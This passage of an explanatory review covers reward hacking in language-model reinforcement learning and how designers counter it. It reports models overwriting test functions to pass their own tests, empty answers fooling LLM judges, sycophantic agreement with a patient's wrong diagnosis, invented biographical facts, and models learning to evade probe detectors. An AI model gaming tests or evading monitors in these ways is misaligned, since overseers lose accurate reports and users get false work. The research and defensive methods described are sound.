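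A solution earned 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for correct formatting. Training lasted 200 steps, with 256 answers per step, and the researchers ran each condition with three random seeds. They counted an answer as an exploit if it passed the model's own version of the tests but failed the real ones.

Before training, Qwen3-4B replaced or tried to replace the tests in 0.09% of its answers. In every run without a remedy, the model discovered the exploit within about 80 to 100 steps. By the end of training, it exploited the loophole on about 79% of new problems, and on another 14% it solved the problem but still replaced the test function. The researchers varied the function's name in this evaluation, so the model hadn't just memorised one name.

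In the control run, which used the same problems with the loophole closed, exploits stayed at about 0%. This loophole is easy to close by loading the tests after the model's code, so that the real function replaces the model's. It is safer still to run the tests in a separate process that exchanges only inputs and outputs with the model's code, because code that shares a process with its tests can interfere with them in other ways. Neither change stops a model from recognising the test inputs and returning stored answers, so designers still need the withheld tests described in the section on diagnosis.

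### Ensembles of reward models

Designers can't close a loophole in this way when a reward model supplies the score, because the reward model's mistakes come from what it learned. An early proposal was to train several reward models and distrust an answer when their scores for it disagree.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They compared three ways of combining the scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus λ times the variance. Suppose four models give a flawed answer a score of 2 and the fifth mistakenly gives it 7, while all five give a better answer 2.5. The flawed answer has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. The other two rules are more cautious and rank the better answer higher, because the flawed answer's lowest score is 2 and, with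 λ = 0.5, its variance of 4 reduces its combined score to 1.

Coste and colleagues followed the experimental design of Gao and colleagues, using a gold reward model to score the answers. They also made a quarter of the preference labels wrong, since human judges often disagree. When they picked the best of up to 12,500 answers, the cautious rules showed no overoptimisation, and the gold score was up to about 75% higher than with a single reward model.

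In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation on their own, and adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance. With an ensemble, a much weaker KL penalty can therefore be enough, at least for the 1.4-billion-weight policy tested.

An ensemble fails when its members make the same mistake. If all five had given the flawed answer a score of 7, none of the three rules would have rejected it. Members that start from the same pretrained model and learn from the same preferences are likely to share mistakes. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports that Eisenstein and colleagues found ensembles worked better when each member was pretrained separately from scratch, which takes far more compute. The same paper proposes an ensemble that needs less compute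 because its members share one network and differ only in a final layer, but these members have even more in common.

### Training a judge on answers that fool it

Designers who know which answers fool a reward model can train it to reject them. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* after one of their training runs collapsed. The reward came from a language model acting as a judge, which received the question, a correct reference answer and the policy's answer, and checked whether the two answers matched. The policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and contained only openings such as "Solution", but the judge kept accepting them.

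Other judges from that period had the same weakness. On one mixed set of questions, Qwen2.5-72B, the judge from the collapsed run, accepted the word "Solution" alone as a correct answer 69.2% of the time, compared with 22.2% for GPT-4o and 0.9% for Claude 4.

The repair took four steps:

1. The researchers drew 20,000 questions from an existing set of 160,000 examples for training judges.
2. A language model wrote a step-by-step solution to each.
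3. They kept only the first sentence, which usually announces a solution without giving one, and labelled it wrong.
4. They trained new judges on the original examples and these 20,000 together.

Zhao and colleagues then tested the new judges with ten empty answers that didn't appear in the added examples. On the mixed set, the 7-billion-weight judge rejected all ten every time. On a harder set, the 32-billion-weight judge still accepted a bare comma 5.1% of the time, although they describe the error rates as near zero everywhere. That rate is high for a policy that produces hundreds of answers per step and needs only an occasional reward to learn from. The extra examples didn't make the judges too strict. The smaller judge's agreement with human judgments was 0.90, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

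Designers can also reduce the problem without retraining. Zhao and colleagues found that leaving the question out of the judge's prompt helped substantially, but asking the judge to reason first or taking a majority vote didn't reliably help. Larger judges were often worse. On the mixed set, Qwen2.5-72B accepted the empty answers 51.4% of the time on average, compared with 9.0% for Qwen2.5-7B.

### Penalties and screening with a perfect detector

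The Qwen3-4B experiment also tested leaving the loophole open and using a detector to look for exploits. The first detector had access to the real tests, so it made no mistakes. This setup shows how well penalties and screening could work at best, though designers with such a detector could simply use the real tests as the reward.

With this detector, a penalty of 3 points reduced exploits to about 0%, and screening reduced them to 0.9%. Both remedies also produced models that solved significantly more problems than those from the control run. The researchers hadn't expected this and suggest that a related bad habit may develop even when the loophole is closed.

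They had expected screening to remove all exploits, since no exploit contributed to training. The remaining 0.9% seems to come from answers that solved the problem but also replaced the test function. These answers passed the real tests, so the detector did not flag them and they earned the full reward. The model therefore learned to replace the function more often. When it then fails to solve a problem, its own function still passes the wrong solution, which is an exploit. A penalty discourages this because the model loses 3 points whenever it replaces the function and its solution is wrong, whereas screening deducts nothing.

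To imitate imperfect detectors, the researchers reversed the perfect detector's verdict at random in 10% or 30% of cases. Penalties still suppressed exploits better than screening did, but they did more damage to learning because a penalty applies to a whole answer. If the detector wrongly flags a correct solution, the penalty cancels the 3 points it earned, and training treats it like a wrong one. Screening only removes such a solution from the update. Across all the detectors, models trained with screening solved 2.3 percentage points more problems than those trained with penalties at the same detector accuracy (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 4.3).

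Screening out the answers that a detector flags gives the exploits it misses a larger share of the update. If 10 of the 256 answers in a step are undetected exploits, they make up 4% of the update when nothing is discarded, but 18% when the detector discards 200 other answers. Correct solutions are rare on hard problems, so these few highly rewarded exploits can dominate the update. In one run, the detector was discarding more than half of the answers when the exploit took over.

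Inoculation prompting gave only partial protection in this experiment. Some runs ended with few exploits once the researchers removed the instruction, while others had learned the exploit almost completely. The most protective instruction told the model to make the tests pass and described the loophole, but it reduced coding performance the most.

*Countdown-Code* found a similar trade-off with a 7-billion-weight Qwen model that had already picked up the exploit from its training examples. Every remedy it compares held exploits below 20%. Inoculation prompting worked faster than penalties, but the true reward fell early in training and only partly recovered, whereas it kept improving with penalties. Filtering the exploits out of the training examples before reinforcement learning kept exploits near zero throughout, and the true reward reached about 0.78.

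Most runs with a penalty or screening either stayed clean or produced exploits in 40–60% of answers. With the detector that was right 90% of the time, penalties left exploits in an average of 15% of answers, but this averaged one failed run with two successful ones. A designer who had trained only once could have concluded that the remedy worked perfectly or hardly at all.

### How large a penalty has to be

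A penalty deters an exploit only if the exploit's average reward falls below that of an honest attempt. In the earlier example, replacing the test file earned the programmer 1 and an honest attempt earned 0.2. Let t be the share of exploits that the detector flags, f the share of honest attempts it flags by mistake, and P the penalty. The exploit is worse than an honest attempt on average when

1 − tP < 0.2 − fP

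which gives

P > 0.8 / (t − f)

If the detector flags 90% of exploits and 10% of honest attempts, the penalty has to be above 1.0 to deter the exploit. If it flags the same share of exploits but half of honest attempts, the penalty has to be above 2.0, because honest attempts are penalised more often. If it flags both equally often, no penalty can deter the exploit.

Raising the penalty to make up for a poor detector also makes the reward noisier. The flags on honest attempts vary the reward with a standard deviation of

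P · √(f(1 − f))

The standard deviation of the reward is 0.3 in the first case, with a penalty of 1, and 1.0 in the second, with a penalty of 2. An honest attempt that passes two-fifths of the tests instead of one-fifth earns only 0.2 more. Estimating an average reward with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 9 attempts in the first case and 100 in the second.

The penalty needed also depends on the problem. If the programmer can't solve any part of it, an honest attempt earns 0, and the penalty must be above 1.25 with the first detector.

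The same thing happened in the experiment with Qwen3-4B. With the 90% detector and a penalty of 3, an exploit earned 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 on average. Honest attempts earned about 1.25 if the model solved 35% of the problems, so on average the penalty was large enough. But a wrong solution that the detector didn't flag earned only 0.5, so exploiting still earned more on problems the model couldn't solve. In the failed run, the detector missed a few exploits at around step 50, and by step 100 exploits made up about a fifth of all answers. The researchers suggest a penalty of 4, which would lower an exploit's average reward to −0.1. Allowing for false alarms, the formula gives a minimum penalty of 3.75 for these problems.

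Training doesn't always follow the incentive that the formula describes. A detector that is right 70% of the time would need a penalty of at least 7.5 on problems the model can't solve. The researchers used 3, yet none of the three penalty runs with that detector ended with exploits in more than 20% of answers. With so few runs, this may be luck. The frequent false penalties may also have slowed learning overall, including learning of the exploit.

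### Detectors that designers can build

The experiment included two detectors that didn't depend on the real tests: a probe, which is a small classifier applied to the model's internal activity, and the language model Claude Haiku 4.5, which judged the written code. The probe was right only about 80% of the time during training, but no run with a probe penalty learned the exploit, and one run with probe screening did. The judge caught roughly 85–95% of exploits but also raised many false alarms. A penalty based on its verdicts gave some protection, but two of the three runs that used it for screening failed. Both uses of the judge clearly reduced how much the model learned.

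*Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, a conference paper on this work, adds a medical task and concludes that such interventions "offer a viable path" to controlling exploits. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) reported less encouraging results in a longer follow-up, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They trained the same model on the same loophole for 400 steps with ten seeds, and most runs that combined a simple probe or judge with a penalty learned the exploit.

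The longer runs and larger number of seeds may explain part of the difference. The probes also differed, as the earlier one had learned from examples of this loophole and the later one from other datasets. When Wong and colleagues trained a probe on exploits from three unprotected runs, it suppressed the exploit in new runs too. But designers who have collected examples of an exploit often know enough to close the loophole, which is a better repair than using a probe.

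Accuracy before training was a poor guide to how well a detector would work. Simulated detectors that made random errors did at least as well as real ones with the same or higher accuracy. A model trained against a detector can learn to evade it instead of giving up the exploit. This is one reason Wong and colleagues recommend screening over penalties when the detector is a probe.

More capable judges gave better results in training. All the judges did about equally well on a fixed test, but models trained with GLM 5.1 as the judge solved 19.4% of new problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained with Qwen3 235B. The untrained model solves about 12%, so training with the weaker judge brought almost no improvement. This seems to conflict with Zhao and colleagues' finding that larger judges are often easier to fool, but the tasks were different, and size isn't the same as capability. Designers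 should test the judge they plan to use and keep checking its verdicts during training.

The right penalty strength was also hard to find. Light or infrequent penalties didn't stop the exploit. When Wong and colleagues made the penalty proportional to the detector's score and gave it twice the weight of a correct answer, 40% of runs collapsed into giving only wrong answers.

Using easier problems helped even without a detector. Every unprotected run learned the exploit on the standard problems, 20% of which the model could initially solve. On an easier set, where it could initially solve 49%, only 60% of runs learned it, and those runs took about 70 steps longer on average. The results hardly changed when Wong and colleagues doubled the length of training on the easier set, so the easier problems seem to have done more than delay the exploit. This fits the earlier calculation for the KL penalty,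 in which an exploit spread less when honest attempts sometimes earned the full reward.

Wong and colleagues then combined easier problems with a more sensitive detector, and added either a better judge or, for the probe, screening. On medical questions, the model exploited the reward by agreeing with a patient's wrong guess about the diagnosis. The combination reduced the rate of this exploit by 22 to 23 percentage points, to about the level of the control run. On short biographies, the model added invented facts because the reward favoured detail. The judge reduced this exploit by 86 percentage points, but the probe reduced it by only 9 because it caught only about 30% of the exploits that emerged during training.

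In *When Reward Hacking Rebounds*, Wu (2026) found that a penalty built into training suppressed exploits more robustly than steering the model's internal activity while it generates answers.

### Penalties written during training

All of these detectors need someone to say beforehand what they should look for, at least in general terms. Dynalize, a method from Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, writes the descriptions as exploits appear. It is meant for open-ended tasks, where no program can check the answer. The method works as follows:

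1. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 of the policy's recent answers, along with their reward-model scores.
2. It looks for a bad habit that the reward model seems to favour and writes a description of it.
3. A smaller language model checks every new answer against all the current descriptions.
4. The program subtracts 0.5 from the reward for each description that fits.
5. It drops a description once none of the sampled answers fit it.

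For example, an answer that scores 1.2 but shows three bad habits ends up with −0.3, below a plain answer that scores 0.4 and shows none.

Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps, once to reply to patients in counselling and once to write short stories. They measured quality with separate benchmarks. The table gives the best score at any point and the average late in training (steps 150 to 200). The counselling scale runs from 1 to 6 and the writing scale from 0 to 100.

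| Reward | Counselling, best | Counselling, late | Writing, best | Writing, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 | 58.9 | 56.0 |
| With written penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 | 62.1 | 60.8 |

When training used the reward model alone, the reward kept rising while quality peaked and then fell. About 60% of counselling replies eventually began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The penalties reduced such habits but did not remove them all. Late in training, counselling replies still matched nearly two descriptions of these habits on average, compared with more than four without penalties.

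Designers could get part of the benefit with less work by stopping ordinary training at its best point, which would give 3.69 in counselling, two-thirds of the way from 3.39 to 3.84. However, they would need a trustworthy measure of quality during training to find that point. The language model that wrote the penalties also judged the counselling benchmark, which could have favoured the method, but the gaps were at least as large with two other judges. A more serious limitation is that the counselling comparison used only one run of each method.

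Baldo and colleagues also used the exploits they had found to retrain the counselling reward model, much as Zhao and colleagues had done with their judge. They added about 15,000 pairs that ranked an answer without the bad habits above one with them. A policy trained on the new reward model exploited it too, mostly through different habits. Zhao and colleagues had tested their judges on a fixed list of empty answers, which is easier to withstand than a policy that keeps searching for exploits.

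The way Baldo and colleagues chose the pairs may also have contributed. They required each preferred answer to score in the top quarter according to the old reward model, so the new model could have inherited any of the old one's biases that the descriptions didn't cover.

### Splitting a learned reward

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, start after reinforcement learning has finished. They try to reconstruct what the training rewarded, then separate the useful part from the exploitable part. They don't need the original reward model, only answers from the language model before and after training:

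1. For each prompt, they collect one answer from the trained model and four from the earlier one.
2. They train a new reward network to pick out the trained model's answer, so it learns to give high scores to whatever the training encouraged.
3. A sparse autoencoder, a network that describes the reward network's internal activity as a combination of a few features, splits each score into a sum of contributions.
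4. They mark a feature as exploitable if it raises the scores of known exploits and its average contribution there is more than two standard deviations above normal.
5. They train the language model further on the remaining, clean part of the score, or on the clean part minus a multiple of the exploitable part.

Suppose a padded answer scores 5, of which 3 is clean and 2 is exploitable, and a concise answer scores 4, of which 3.5 is clean and 0.5 is exploitable. The padded answer has the higher total, but the concise one leads by 3.5 to 3 if only the clean part counts. Its lead widens if the exploitable part is subtracted a second time, which leaves the concise answer with 3 and the padded one with 1.

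The table shows results from three separate tests. The true reward comes from a trusted reward model, and the gap is how far the proxy reward exceeds it. The win rate measures quality against answers of the same length, so a model can't raise it by writing more. The last column gives the share of harmless requests that the model refused.

| Training method | True reward | Gap | Win rate at equal length | Harmless requests refused |
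|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original proxy reward | 3.52 | 1.86 | 50.0% | 23.4% |
| KL penalty | 3.78 | 1.42 | 54.8% | 18.2% |
| Length penalty | 3.85 | 1.32 | 56.2% | 16.8% |
| Clean part only | 4.21 | 0.62 | 63.5% | 10.8% |
| Clean part minus exploitable part | 4.38 | 0.41 | 67.2% | 8.2% |
| Imitating its own cleanest answers | 4.12 | 0.71 | 71.8% | 11.5% |

Subtracting the exploitable part closed more than three-quarters of the gap. It also reduced needless refusals without making the model accept more harmful requests. The last method generates several answers to each prompt and trains the model to imitate the one with the best corrected score. It took half the computation and had the highest win rate, although Beigi and colleagues rank it last among their methods. The table shows only one strength of KL penalty, and a better-tuned penalty might have narrowed the difference.

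The reported rank correlations between the reconstruction and the original reward models range from 0.81 to 0.89, although the paper's introduction claims a correlation of at least 0.89 with every model. Different rewards can also produce the same behaviour, so a feature marked as exploitable belongs to one possible explanation of what the model learned. Some of these features may be useful in moderation. For instance, the method marked unnecessary caveats as exploitable, but a model that never adds a caveat would be worse.

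IR³ requires about 100 to 500 known exploits, so it suits a model whose fault the designers have already seen. Dynalize requires none, but the exploits must be visible in the text, and another language model must be able to recognise them as bad habits. Dynalize can also act before training has used all its computation on a flawed reward. Nobody has compared the two methods on the same task, and the main IR³ experiments used Llama-2-7B, a much older and smaller model.

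### Repairs in commercial training

There is less public evidence on repairs to the rewards used to train commercial models than on the exploits. Wong and colleagues cite two developers' reports from 2026, but only as examples of exploits in the training of leading models. OpenAI's report concerns a model's fascination with goblins, and Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview concerns a model that cheated on machine-learning tasks by using the test data. Africa and Holmes cite one remedy from Anthropic's risk reports, inoculation prompting, which leaves the reward unchanged.

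*Steering RL Training* cites a large-model result from MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, who found that penalties from a perfect detector limited the spread of misconduct from reward hacking to other behaviour. This supports using penalties at a larger scale, but doesn't show how well they would work with a detector that makes ordinary errors.

### Costs and limits

Closing a loophole takes the designers some engineering work but adds almost no computation to training. The other repairs add computation to every run. In the Qwen3-4B experiment, a run took about 3 hours on four processors. Adding a probe raised this to about 3.5 hours on five processors, nearly 50% more computation, though the researchers think they could reduce this. Dynalize has to run a judge on every answer.

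Coste and colleagues consider the compute needed for ensembles small compared with that for pretraining a larger reward model. But *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) points out that ensembles need extra memory and computation even when each member is only a small adapter on a shared model.

Detectors work worst on the hardest problems, where honest attempts receive almost no reward. Designers can start with easier problems, but if they want the model to learn to solve hard ones, they will eventually have to include those too. Wong and colleagues warn that better detectors are "not a substitute for careful environment design".

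A penalty or screening rule cannot act on an exploit that its detector misses. If a detector flags code that replaces the test function but misses code that stores the expected answers, penalties make the second exploit relatively more rewarding. The training reward will look high and the number of flags low while this happens, so designers need to read a sample of highly rewarded answers that the detector did not flag.
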